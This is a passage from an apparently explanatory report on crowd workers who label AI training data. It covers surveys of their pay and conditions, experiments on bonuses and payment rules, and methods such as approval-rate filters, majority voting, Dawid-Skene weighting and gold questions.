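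For 69% of respondents, the employer set an estimated time for each task. More than half of this group said the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker said the company would pay for only five minutes of a video review even if it took ten. A former worker at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, said that on some projects a task expired at the time limit and paid nothing.

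A cap on paid minutes makes these workers' hourly wage close to a piece rate. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, flat pay removes the reason to rush, but the cap restores it because workers are not paid for any extra time they spend being careful.

Only 14% of surveyed workers said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, and 36% called them very unclear. Thirty-one percent had been suspended, usually without pay. One former Outlier worker lost access for three months over an alleged breach of the community guidelines, until a manager intervened. The worker suspected an automated flag. If workers think suspensions are arbitrary, the threat of one gives them less reason to be careful, because they don't expect care to protect them.

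All this is good evidence that many of these workers felt pressure to hurry and couldn't count on a steady income. But nobody checked the respondents' labels or compared them with those of better-paid people, so it isn't evidence that low pay caused bad labels. Badly paid projects may also have worse instructions. One fact-checker in the survey guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of the unusable work. To separate the effects of pay and instructions, researchers have to vary the pay while keeping the task the same.

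### What companies advertise now

Job adverts quote much higher pay. On 5 December 2026, the front page of AITraining.jobs, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), showed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates, with a typical range of $35 to $150. *The AI Training Rate Card*, on the same site, compares median rates by company. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* estimates pay in early 2026 by level of experience. Mercor, which recruits labellers itself, drew on its own openings and on general job sites.

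| Kind of work | Advertised hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level generalist | $12 to $25 | Mercor |
| Mid-level | $25 to $53 | Mercor |
| Expert | $75 to $200 or more | Mercor |
| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) to $110 (IXO) | AITraining.jobs |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) to $141 (IXO) | AITraining.jobs |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) to $180 (Handshake AI) | AITraining.jobs |

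Mercor puts general rating and ranking of AI responses in the lowest pay band, alongside image tagging, as work that anyone could do. So workers earn about as much for ordinary preference labels as for image labels, which are easier to check. Developers pay high rates mainly for specialist knowledge.

Among roles open to US residents, the best-paying company typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for similar work. If the jobs are comparable, a specialist has much more to lose from a ban at a company near the top of the range than at one near the bottom, where the job would be easy to replace.

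Advertised rates don't show what workers earn, because an advert gives the pay for each paid hour but doesn't guarantee how many there will be, and a project can end early. Someone who gets four paid hours a week at $50, and spends two more on waiting and unpaid tests, makes $200 a week, or about $33 an hour. Each listing also counts equally in the medians, so a post for one surgeon has as much weight as a post that hires a thousand generalists. The $50 median therefore doesn't show that the typical labeller's pay has more than tripled since the 2025 survey.

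### Flexibility and choice

Defenders of Mechanical Turk replied that workers chose it because they could work from home whenever they liked. The best evidence for this is a survey of 4,094 US workers in *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?* (Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023). Earlier surveys had mostly attracted the site's busiest workers. Moss and colleagues instead picked people at random from a list of recent workers, matching the list's mix of experience levels.

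In the first of two surveys, in December 2019, 55.8% of respondents described their time on the site as paid leisure, and only 7.5% called it full-time work. Flexible hours were among the reasons 91.4% gave for working there. About a fifth used the money for essential expenses. Most said they preferred the site to a job in a shop or restaurant at normal pay, and the median respondent would have wanted $20 an hour to leave it for another job. But 65% felt underpaid.

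All the researchers had ties to CloudResearch, which had a commercial interest in the site. Using CloudResearch's records, they calculated that average pay had reached $6.85 an hour by the end of 2019. Much of the apparent conflict with Hara and colleagues' findings comes from the choice of average. When Hara and colleagues averaged over paid tasks instead of workers, their mean was $6.53. Neither mean counts time spent searching for tasks or working on tasks that workers abandoned.

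In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) rejects the argument that workers simply chose low pay. She began working on Mechanical Turk in 2015, after an illness meant she had to work from home when remote jobs were rare, and later became an organiser for Turkopticon, a workers' advocacy group. "I had no meaningful choice," she writes. She grants that the site offered flexibility to carers, single parents and disabled people, but says that they bore its risks and had little power over its rules.

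Both accounts can be true of different workers. About 14% of Moss and colleagues' respondents said their health made it hard to find work elsewhere, as it did for Kauffman. People who preferred the site to a restaurant job may still have had no good options.

The flexibility also had limits. Krista Pawloski, a Mechanical Turk worker whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed, said that well-paid tasks sometimes appeared in the middle of the night, so workers left their computers on and started at 3 am. Respondents to the same survey also valued flexible hours, and many wanted to keep their jobs if pay and conditions improved.

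Label quality depends on the workers who did most of the tasks, not on the typical worker. Moss and colleagues reported that 35% of workers had completed fewer than 100 tasks, while 11.3% had completed more than 5,000. The more tasks people had done, the less likely they were to describe the work as leisure. A requester's labels therefore came disproportionately from people who treated the site as a job.

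These workers had more to lose from a ban than people who did tasks in their spare time. That gave them a reason to work carefully, but also to avoid any answer a requester might reject. When a comparison is close and has no right answer, the safest choice is the response the requester seems to expect, even if the worker prefers the other one.

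## Experiments on whether better pay produces better labels

Better pay improved the work in some experiments on Mechanical Turk and made no difference in others. It tended to help when workers could do better by trying harder and believed that their pay depended on quality. Almost all of these experiments used tasks with right answers, such as finding spelling mistakes. No computer-science preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether changing the pay for preference labels improves them.

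### Raising the price of a task

Mason and Watts (2009) ran an early test on Mechanical Turk, which Watts described in a lecture reported in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*. Workers had to put jumbled traffic-camera images, taken two seconds apart, back in order, which is hard when traffic is slow. Each worker was paid at one of three rates. Those on higher pay did more work but were no more accurate, and the promise of a bonus for accuracy had no measurable effect either.

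Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, the tendency to judge an amount against the first figure seen. Workers who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them. In the same study, a quota, which pays for finishing a set amount of work, got better results for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got a different result. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 planted spelling mistakes. The task paid $0.50. After accepting it, some workers learned they would get another $1 however well they did. These workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those who got only the $0.50.

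Ho and colleagues suspected that an unconditional payment improved the work because workers didn't see it as unconditional, since a requester could still reject the task. To test this, they told half the workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee their basic pay. Among workers with no bonus, this guarantee lowered the average number of mistakes found by 1.5, so the fear of rejection had improved the work about as much as an extra dollar did.

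The risk of rejection also explains how higher pay can improve quality. Suppose a worker thinks the requester will accept careful work 98% of the time and careless work 88% of the time, and needs at least $0.10 more per task to justify the effort of being careful. At $0.50 a task, care raises expected pay by only $0.05. At $1.50, it raises expected pay by $0.15, so the worker gains by being careful.

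Ho and colleagues suggest that Mason and Watts saw no such effect because their instructions had already given workers an idea of what counted as acceptable. The number of tasks may matter too. Mason and Watts let people do as many as they liked, so a higher price also raised the reward for rushing to the next one. Ho and colleagues let each worker do the proofreading task only once, so rushing didn't let anyone do more tasks at that price. Buyers of preference labels usually want many comparisons from each worker, so Mason and Watts's experiment is the closer guide to what a higher piece rate would do.

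### Bonuses for good work

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared fourteen social and financial incentives for workers on Mechanical Turk. Workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers. Of the four schemes that tied pay to the quality of the answers, only the one that penalised workers for disagreeing with others differed significantly from the control group.

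Copying that scheme for preference labels would be risky. As with the peer payments discussed earlier, workers could earn more by using a shared shortcut, and on a question of taste they might also report what they think is popular rather than their own preference.

The other three schemes may have had weak results because the bonus was small, at $0.03 on top of a base payment of $0.30. Ho and colleagues tested this explanation with 451 proofreaders, offering some of them $0.05, $0.50 or $1 for finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. The $0.05 bonus had no effect. Across the range, proofreaders found 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar offered, though most of the improvement had appeared by $0.50.

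Yin and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found that the size of a bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. But the bonuses ranged from $0.04 to $0.32 on a basic payment of $0.01, so even the smallest was four times the basic pay. Every group was offered a bonus, so the bonuses may all have helped by a similar amount. When workers did two tasks of the same kind, they tried harder and did better on the second if the bonus rose, and did worse if it fell. A buyer who starts a project on generous terms and then cuts them could get worse labels than the new rate would normally produce.

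In the first experiment, the $1 bonus for good proofreading raised the average number of mistakes found by 1.3, the same as giving everyone the extra dollar. The bonus cost less because not everyone earned it. Total pay averaged $0.97 a worker, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the dollar, so each additional mistake found cost about $0.36 instead of $0.77.

The exact target mattered less than the size of the bonus. In a further test with 585 workers, asking workers to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes that others found produced similar gains, although the gain at 25% fell just short of statistical significance. A target of 100% produced no significant gain, perhaps because some workers gave up.

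Some workers had a target of five mistakes instead of 25%. This was at least as demanding, since the article contained only 20 mistakes, but the workers with the 25% target found 1.9 more on average. Contract theory predicts that workers will aim just above a pass mark they can see. The workers with the 25% target didn't know the total, so they may have thought they needed more than five and aimed higher. The five-mistake group didn't stop reading any earlier, so they weren't simply quitting once they had found enough.

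### When trying harder doesn't help

Ho and colleagues tried the $1 bonus on three more tasks, keeping the basic pay at $0.50. They also checked whether workers who spent longer on each task produced better work.

| Task | Workers | Did slower workers do better? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 | Yes, by 0.42 mistakes a minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Deciding whether 20 pairs of images were identical | 800 | Yes, by 0.17 pairs a minute | More correct answers than in any other group |
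| Copying out handwriting | 220 | No | No significant effect |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | 400 | No | No significant effect |

The bonus didn't improve results on the last two tasks, for different reasons. Workers on basic pay already copied 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75.4% of the words right in the speech task, but a bonus didn't help them understand the speaker's accent. Ho and colleagues tried three targets on this task, and none made a significant difference.

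The image task also tested whether better-paid workers were just repaying a kindness. Some saw a price of $1.50 from the start, while others accepted the task at $0.50 and then learned that they would get another $1. Both groups did better than workers who got only $0.50 and did not differ significantly from each other, so the surprise itself didn't seem to matter.

The link between time and quality is only a correlation, since careful people may both work slowly and do well. Ho and colleagues still suggest that requesters use it to judge whether a bonus would help, by running a small pilot at a fixed price and plotting quality against time. If the slower workers do no better, a bonus probably won't help.

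Judging AI responses seems to mix tasks where more effort improves the label with tasks where it doesn't. A labeller who reads a long answer to the end may find a contradiction that a skimmer would miss. But higher pay won't make someone better at judging a proof they can't follow, and once a person has read two decent poems, further effort may not change which one they like.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a bonus for accuracy improved fact-checking, one part of this work. They recruited people through Prolific, a site for finding paid study participants, to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Working without AI help, 475 people were right 75.1% of the time on average, against 87.7% for an AI system built for the task. The bonus did not raise people's overall accuracy. Some of the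 bonus runs took place a week later than the runs without a bonus, so the comparison wasn't strictly randomised. Participants also weren't selected for skill at checking facts, and lack of skill may have held them back more than lack of effort.

### Double or nothing

Piece rates usually pay workers nothing for admitting they don't know an answer. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposed a bonus that rewards workers for skipping questions they are unsure of.

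In one example, the requester hides three gold questions in the task. The bonus starts at 10 cents. It doubles for each gold question the worker answers correctly, stays the same for each one skipped, and falls to zero if any answer is wrong. Workers don't know which questions are gold, so they have to treat every question as if it might be.

Suppose the three gold questions each ask for a dog's breed and list ten options. A worker is 90% sure of the first answer, 60% sure of the second and 30% sure of the third.

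| What the worker does | Chance of no wrong answer | Bonus if none is wrong | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips all three | 100% | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Answers the first | 90% | 20 cents | 18 cents |
| Answers the first two | 54% | 40 cents | 21.6 cents |
| Answers all three | 16.2% | 80 cents | 13 cents |

The worker does best by answering the first two and skipping the third. Each attempt multiplies the average bonus by twice the worker's confidence, so answering raises the average bonus only when that confidence is above 50%. The requester can move this threshold by changing the multiplier. If a correct answer raises the bonus by half instead of doubling it, workers should answer only when they are at least two-thirds sure.

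The rule also pays guessers little. Someone who picks breeds at random has a one in 1,000 chance of getting all three right, so their average bonus is less than a tenth of a cent. On questions with two options, a guesser averages 10 cents, compared with 40 cents if the requester split the same 80 cents equally across the three gold questions and paid for each correct answer. But a worker who skips every question also gets 10 cents, so with two options the requester needs a threshold above 50% to make skipping better than guessing.

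Shah and Zhou prove that any penalty milder than losing everything over one mistake fails one of two simple requirements. The first is that workers do best by answering when their confidence is above the threshold and skipping when it is below. The second is that someone who gets every gold question they attempt wrong receives only the minimum payment.

To see why, suppose a worker gets one gold question wrong and skips the second. If the worker also skips the third, every attempted answer is wrong, so the bonus must be zero. At the threshold, answering the third question must pay the same on average as skipping it, so the average bonus for answering must also be zero. Because payments can't be negative, the bonus must be zero even if the third answer is right. The same argument extends to any number of gold questions.

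Shah and Zhou tested the double-or-nothing rule on nine Mechanical Turk tasks, including recognising the Golden Gate Bridge, naming dog breeds and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers used the rule, 35 used a version in which they also reported how sure they were, and 35 had to answer every question and got a fixed amount for each correct gold answer. Workers who could skip questions made far fewer errors on those they attempted, and the total cost was usually the same or lower.

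Some of that improvement is automatic, because skipping removes the answers most likely to be wrong. Shah and Zhou therefore also took majority votes among 3 to 11 workers on the five multiple-choice tasks. The double-or-nothing groups still had fewer errors in most cases, often half as many or fewer. But the comparison group couldn't skip questions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of skipping from that of the payment rule. Shah and Zhou doubted that workers would fully understand the rule after a handful of tasks, and didn't expect moderate changes in the payment amounts to alter the results much.

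The rule assumes that every question has one correct answer. Suppose a requester used three pairs like the goldfish poems as gold questions and treated the more popular poem as correct. A careful reader who agrees with the majority 73% of the time would match all three only 39% of the time (0.73³), and would otherwise lose the whole bonus. With the threshold at 75%, a worker who understood this would skip every such pair, and the requester would get no labels on close comparisons. With a lower threshold, workers with unusual tastes would earn more by choosing the poem they expected to be popular than the one they preferred.

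### Paid workers and volunteers on a question of taste

In *Personalized Feedback Versus Money*, Ye, Reinecke and Robert (2017) studied a task with no right answers. People saw 30 website screenshots for half a second each and rated their visual appeal on a nine-point scale, then rated the same 30 again in a new order. The researchers measured how much each person's two ratings of each website differed.

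One study compared 29,999 volunteers on LabintheWild, a site where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves, with 209 paid workers on Mechanical Turk. At the end, the volunteers saw how their taste compared with other people's. The paid workers got $0.80 for about eight minutes, or roughly $6 an hour, and half of them also saw this comparison.

The volunteers' two ratings differed by 0.85 points on average, slightly less than the 0.95 for ordinary Mechanical Turk workers who got only money. Giving paid workers the feedback as well didn't make them significantly more consistent.

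This doesn't show that money made people careless, because the two groups came from different sites. The volunteers had chosen to visit a site about their own tastes, while most workers on Mechanical Turk were there to earn money. Ye and colleagues matched the groups on demographics but couldn't match them on interest in the task. They also tested experienced workers, who had approval rates above 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks. The experienced workers who got only money differed by 0.86 points on average, almost exactly the same as the volunteers' average. They were paid the same $0.80 as the ordinary workers, so the difference between the two paid groups must come from who they were or what they had at stake.

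Consistency is also an incomplete measure of care, since a worker who gave every website a five would have looked perfectly reliable.

### The missing experiment

Recent studies of bonuses have mostly looked at people working with AI on questions with right answers. In *ChatBench* (2025), people answered maths questions, alone or with a chatbot. One pilot paid a flat $5, and a second added $0.10 for each correct answer, up to $1.30. Accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 comparisons, and conversations with the chatbot were slightly longer. These were separate pilots, so the people in them may have differed in other ways.

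*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) varied which decisions carried a bonus. Offering the same bonus on every decision could misdirect people's effort and lower the combined performance of person and AI. A bonus aimed at the decisions where human judgement added most worked better. The gain was small, about 0.13 standard deviations on decisions where the AI was generally better than people. A developer might likewise get more from a bonus on difficult comparisons than from higher pay for all of them, provided the developer could tell good answers from bad ones.

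The closest study to the missing experiment is a test of gold questions by Liu, Cai and colleagues, in which 90 people on Prolific labelled preferences between AI responses for a bonus. The study varied the type of gold question but not the pay, so it doesn't show whether a larger bonus or a different payment rule would have improved the labels.

In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign workers to different prices and payment rules and have them all judge the same pairs. Suppose that doubling the price from $0.20 to $0.40 raised the share of pairs that workers judged properly from 80% to 90%. In the model from the section on economic theory, with c at 0.3, their agreement with an expert would rise only from 62% to 63.5%. The researchers would need about 16,000 labels at each price to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would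 cost about $10,000 in pay, plus the expert's labels and any fees. They would need more labels if some workers were generally more careful than others, as is likely.

On very clear pairs, with c at 0.9, agreement would rise from 86% to 90.5%, and about 800 labels at each price would be enough. But workers can get many clear pairs right at a glance, so higher pay could appear to make no difference on those pairs even if it made people read close comparisons more carefully. The researchers would also have to let people do as many tasks as they wanted, since a limit would remove the reason to rush.

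## Tests of reputation scores, hidden test questions and repeated labelling

Bonuses and bans work only if the buyer can tell careful answers from careless ones. On task marketplaces, buyers mostly filtered workers by approval rate, took a majority vote among several workers, or hid gold questions, which have known answers, among ordinary tasks. An approval rate of at least 95% was a good sign of careful work on Mechanical Turk in 2014, but by 2024 it was almost useless. Voting removes workers' independent mistakes but not the ones they share. Gold questions catch people who aren't reading, but they need clear answers, so they reveal little about how workers handle close comparisons.

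### How the approval rate stopped working

In 2014, Eyal Peer and two other researchers tested the usual 95% cut-off for approval rates. They gave a personality survey to 458 Mechanical Turk workers above the cut-off and 236 below it. Most of the workers also saw attention checks, such as a question about whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television. Among those who saw the checks, 2.6% of the highly rated workers failed at least one, compared with 33.9% of the others. Adding the checks didn't improve the highly rated workers' data, so the researchers concluded that requesters could rely on the approval rate alone.

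When the researchers tried to repeat the comparison, they couldn't find enough workers with low approval rates. They reposted the task daily and raised the pay, but after ten days only 30 people with rates below 90% had taken part. They thought the most likely explanation was that the rating system was driving careless workers off the site. They also raised a less encouraging possibility, that requesters were approving too much work and inflating everyone's score.

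Later evidence suggests that approval rates were inflated. Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, opened a survey to anyone on the site and looked up the strictest approval requirement each worker had met. Of 250 workers, 246 had an approval rate of at least 95%, so the standard filter would have excluded four people. The answers were still good at that point, with 79% of the open group passing all four attention checks, compared with 81% of a filtered group.

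Answers soon got worse while reputation scores stayed high. In September 2020, Peer, Rothschild and colleagues ran the same survey on several sites without any filters (*Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, 2021). On Mechanical Turk, 45.5% of participants passed both attention checks, compared with 68.7% on Prolific. Yet the median approval rate participants reported was 98% on every site.

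A March 2021 study admitted only people with at least 95% approval and 100 past submissions. Mechanical Turk workers still failed more checks than Prolific participants and misunderstood the instructions more often. A third group came from Mechanical Turk through CloudResearch, which blocked workers it had found unreliable. This group did about as well as Prolific's. Both Mechanical Turk groups had passed the same approval filter, so CloudResearch's own screening probably made the difference. Within the filtered groups, people with higher approval rates still did slightly better overall.

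Three of the five researchers worked for Prolific. *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?* (2021) pointed out these ties and objected to the researchers' claim, in an earlier version of their paper, that using other sites might misuse research money. The researchers later corrected some of their figures on dishonesty, but this didn't change their conclusions. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023) also found that participants from Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks than those from Mechanical Turk.

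*Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) reports that CloudResearch assessed about 165,000 Mechanical Turk workers and blocked about 65,000 of them, or 39%. Most of the researchers had ties to the company, which had a commercial interest in showing that approval rates weren't enough.

*Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (Shimoni and Axelrod, 2025) reports the clearest test of filtering workers by reputation. Between May and September 2024, the study compared workers admitted without any requirement, workers with at least 95% approval, and workers with Amazon's Masters qualification. Each person answered a questionnaire that asked everything twice in different words and included five attention checks, such as whether a person diagnosed with cancer was likely to feel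 glad.

Fewer than 20% of workers passed all five checks in both the unfiltered group and the group with 95% approval, compared with at least 90% in the Masters group. Shimoni and Axelrod also measured how closely each person's answers to the original questions matched their answers to the reworded ones. The average correlation was about 0.7 for Masters workers and 0.11 for unfiltered workers, and the 95% group did not do significantly better than the unfiltered one. A second experiment with a different questionnaire gave similar results.

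Workers passed the cancer question only if they chose the strongest level of disagreement. This strict rule may have failed some people who were paying attention, but it can't explain the weak correlations. A more important limitation is that Shimoni and Axelrod set no minimum number of past tasks, so their filter let in all newcomers. Of 110 psychology papers from 2024 that used the site, only 8.1% set such a minimum.

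A stricter filter might have worked better. *A panel for lemons?* found that requesters rated workers so generously that the ratings distinguished them only at the extremes, and recommended a 99% cut-off. The Masters workers whom Shimoni and Axelrod asked had an average approval rate of 99.67%. But when Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed workers for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, they required 97% approval and 100 completed tasks, and still had to discard 59 of the 207 responses as spam or incomplete.

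Masters status was the best of these filters, but it was hard to use on a large scale. Huang and colleagues report that Amazon no longer offered it to workers who had joined after 2019. Shimoni and Axelrod recruited 161 Masters workers across both experiments and didn't know how many more they could have found. A closed group like this could be large enough for a survey that needs fifty careful people, but might be too small to produce a million preference labels.

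### Why requesters approved bad work

A worker's approval rate fell only when a requester rejected a submission, and most requesters rarely did. Edelman, Moss and Rosenzweig, writing for CloudResearch, report that almost 90% of researchers on its platform rejected fewer than 1% of submissions, and only 4% ever rejected more than 5%. University ethics boards discouraged rejections, and researchers worried about the workers' welfare. As *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (2026) notes, academics are usually expected to pay everyone who finishes a study, so an account that produces bad data can keep a high approval rate.

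Checking also took time, and rejecting someone's work could lead to complaints and bad reviews. The requester had to deal with this, while most of the benefit went to whoever hired the worker next. It was easier to approve everything or let the system approve the work automatically.

Suppose requesters check one submission in ten, reject the wrong answers they find and approve everything else. A worker who guesses at random on two-option questions gets half of them wrong on average, so requesters reject only 5% of the worker's submissions. The resulting 95% approval rate is just enough to pass the usual filter. If requesters also approve some of the wrong answers they find, the rate is higher.

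In *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools*, Amazon told requesters to select workers with high approval ratings and to reject low-quality work. But in its guide to approving and rejecting work, Amazon told them to reject work only if the worker had clearly made no effort, and a requester can't tell from a single click on a two-choice question whether the worker read it.

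The 95% filter may also have become less useful because it was so popular. Workers below the cut-off could get few tasks, so they had little reason to stay unless they could start again with a new account. Once nearly everyone left on the site was above 95%, the filter excluded almost nobody. A high rate also doesn't show that a worker did the task without a chatbot (see the next section).

### Careful workers with bad scores

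Workers, by contrast, complained that one requester could ruin a good record. Those in Huang and colleagues' survey were very worried about their approval rates and frustrated when requesters rejected their work automatically or without giving a reason. They avoided requesters who rejected a lot of work or communicated badly.

Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk* describes a requester called AI Insights that posted more than 75,000 simple multiple-choice tasks. AI Insights had a 99% approval rate for submitted work, so the tasks looked safe and workers finished them quickly. It then rejected everything without explanation. Its approval rate fell to 5% the next day, and Amazon declined to intervene.

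In a later update, Turkopticon said 35 affected workers had reported 3,639 submissions, or about 104 each. Only four of them had got any rejections reversed. If a worker with 990 approvals out of 1,000 had another 104 tasks rejected at once, their approval rate would drop from 99% to 89.7%, and they would need 1,176 approvals in a row to get back to 95%.

Turkopticon's petition *End the Harm of Mass Rejections*, signed by more than a thousand people, asked Amazon to limit how many rejections could count against a worker when a requester rejected everything, and suggested a limit of ten a day. With that limit, the same worker's approval rate would have dropped only to 98%, though the requester could still have refused to pay for all 104 tasks.

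A reputation score would be even less reliable for preference labels. One requester named in the open letter gave "Wrong Answer" as the reason for a rejection, but a preference can't be wrong in that sense. A requester who rejected every answer that disagreed with the majority on pairs like the goldfish poems would give a careful worker an approval rate of about 73%. If the requester accepted all preferences, even workers who never read the responses would have a perfect score.

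### Majority votes

Buyers who couldn't identify careful workers in advance could buy several answers to each item and combine them. Suppose each of five workers is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority is right if at least three of them are right:

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94

If five workers are each right 80% of the time, their majority answer is right 94% of the time. At $0.20 an answer, this costs the buyer $1 per item. Snow and colleagues used this method to get labels close to expert quality from workers who were individually worse than experts.

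If all five workers make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single worker, and the buyer has paid five times as much for no gain in accuracy. Real crowds probably fall between this case and fully independent mistakes. Suppose 10% of items mislead everyone, and workers make independent mistakes on the rest, so that each is still right 80% of the time overall. The majority of five is then right 89% of the time, and adding more workers cannot raise this above 90%. On items that mislead most people, voting lowers accuracy. If each worker has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

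Some good evidence for crowds comes from fact-checking, which is closer to judging AI responses than labelling photographs is. For *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano (2023) collected thousands of judgements from paid workers on whether statements were true, and found that the workers often agreed with experts. Soprano also studied the cognitive biases that affect these judgements. Voting won't cancel out a bias that most workers share, because the bias pushes their answers the same way.

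Majority voting also distorts preferences when people judge carefully but disagree. If 73% of careful readers prefer poem A, a majority of five will choose A about 87% of the time. A reward model trained on these majority labels would learn a score gap of about 1.9 between the poems, although the readers' preferences imply a gap of 1. The buyer can avoid this by keeping all five answers, but that also keeps every careless answer along with the real disagreement.

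### Estimating each worker's accuracy without an answer key

A plain majority vote counts the best and worst workers equally. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a way to weight them without knowing the right answers in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They designed it for patient records, which can contain errors even when the true answer is unknowable. Buyers of labels later used it for crowd workers.

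Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a page of documentation for software that combines crowd labels, describes the two calculations that the method repeats. In practice, it works like this:

1. Take a majority vote on each item as a first guess at the true label.
2. Compare each worker's answers with these guesses, and estimate how often the worker gives each answer when a particular label is true.
3. Use these error rates to work out the probability of each possible label for every item, so that reliable workers count for more.
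4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose one worker who is right 90% of the time chooses response B, and two workers who are each right 60% of the time choose A. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if B is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if A is better. If both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand, the method gives B a 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80% chance of being better, although A won the vote.

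The method also handles some kinds of gaming well. Someone who always picks the first response gives the same answer whichever one is better, so their answers contain no information and the method ends up giving them no weight. A worker who is too quick to call responses harmful can still be useful, because the method estimates how often they flag harmless responses separately from how often they miss harmful ones, and corrects for the habit.

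Like the weighted vote that Snow and colleagues used, Dawid-Skene assumes that workers make their mistakes independently, so it can do worse than a plain vote when workers share a shortcut. Suppose three careful workers are each right 80% of the time and two others always choose the longer response, which is better on 60% of pairs.

| How the buyer combines the answers | Share of pairs labelled correctly |
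|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three careful workers | 90% |
| Majority vote of all five | 80% |
| Dawid-Skene with all five | 60% |

In the first round, the two workers who choose by length agree with the majority on 79% of pairs, while each careful worker agrees on 77%. The length-choosers therefore start with slightly more weight. Because they always agree with each other, their estimated accuracy rises with each round. By the end, the method labels the longer response as better in every pair, and it estimates that the length-choosers are right 100% of the time and the careful workers only 56%.

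These figures come from applying the steps to a large set of such pairs, not from an experiment. Just two workers out of five are enough here.

*Deep learning from crowds* describes a later version of the method that gives each worker a single quality score, so that a buyer can remove the workers with the lowest scores. In this example, the three careful workers would score lowest, and removing them would make the problem worse. To notice the mistake, the buyer needs some answers from outside that crowd.

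### Gold questions that look like ordinary tasks

Gold questions provide such answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend that these questions have near-certain answers and look like ordinary tasks. If the answer is uncertain, careful workers will fail because their tastes differ. If the question looks unusual, workers can pay attention to it and rush through everything else.

To find suitable questions for preference labelling, they use an existing reward model. For each pair, the model estimates the probability p that people will prefer the first response, and the buyer calculates:

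certainty = 2 × |p − ½|

A pair has a certainty of 0 if the model predicts an even split of opinion and 1 if it predicts that everyone will agree. The goldfish poems, at 73%, have a certainty of 0.46. The buyer uses the pairs with the highest certainty as gold questions, which experts can check beforehand. These pairs look like the rest of the dataset that the workers are labelling because they come from it. In most of the six datasets that Liu, Cai and colleagues examined, the model's predictions matched more than 90% of the existing labels among the tenth of pairs with the highest certainty.

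This saves a lot of expert time, but it could also let workers pass the test by choosing the longer response. If the reward model learned from people who favoured long answers, it may be most confident about pairs in which the longer response wins. An expert could prevent this by adding pairs in which the shorter response is clearly better.

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their approach with 90 people on Prolific. Each person chose the safer response in each of nine pairs of AI responses, of which seven were ordinary pairs and two were gold questions. For 45 people, the gold questions were realistic pairs that the reward model had picked. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. Everyone knew they would earn a bonus worth half their basic pay only if they passed the attention check.

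| Gold questions | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, people who passed | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic questions separated accurate workers from inaccurate ones somewhat better. But each person labelled only seven ordinary pairs, so the gaps amount to about 0.8 and 0.5 of a pair. With 45 people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Two questions are also too few to judge an individual, because someone guessing has a one in four chance of getting both right. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few dozen, or up to a hundred.

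The attention checks in Shimoni and Axelrod's larger study support the idea that test questions should blend in. Two of the checks were arithmetic problems such as 17 − 12, which stood out among statements about mobile phones. Nearly everyone got them right, including people whose other answers were unreliable. Two less obvious checks asked whether a runner would be tired after a marathon in great heat and whether a student would be upset after failing an important exam. Removing everyone who failed any of the four checks raised the average correlation among unfiltered workers only from 0.11 to 0.16. Passing a few checks was therefore weak evidence that someone had read the rest of the questionnaire.

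Some requesters also set a minimum time for each task, but workers told Huang and colleagues that they often did something else until the time was up. Edelman and colleagues warn that even attentive people fail some trick questions, and that pass rates on some checks vary with education and race. They advise requesters not to reject anyone for failing a single check.

Researchers have also shown that workers who cooperate can identify gold questions.

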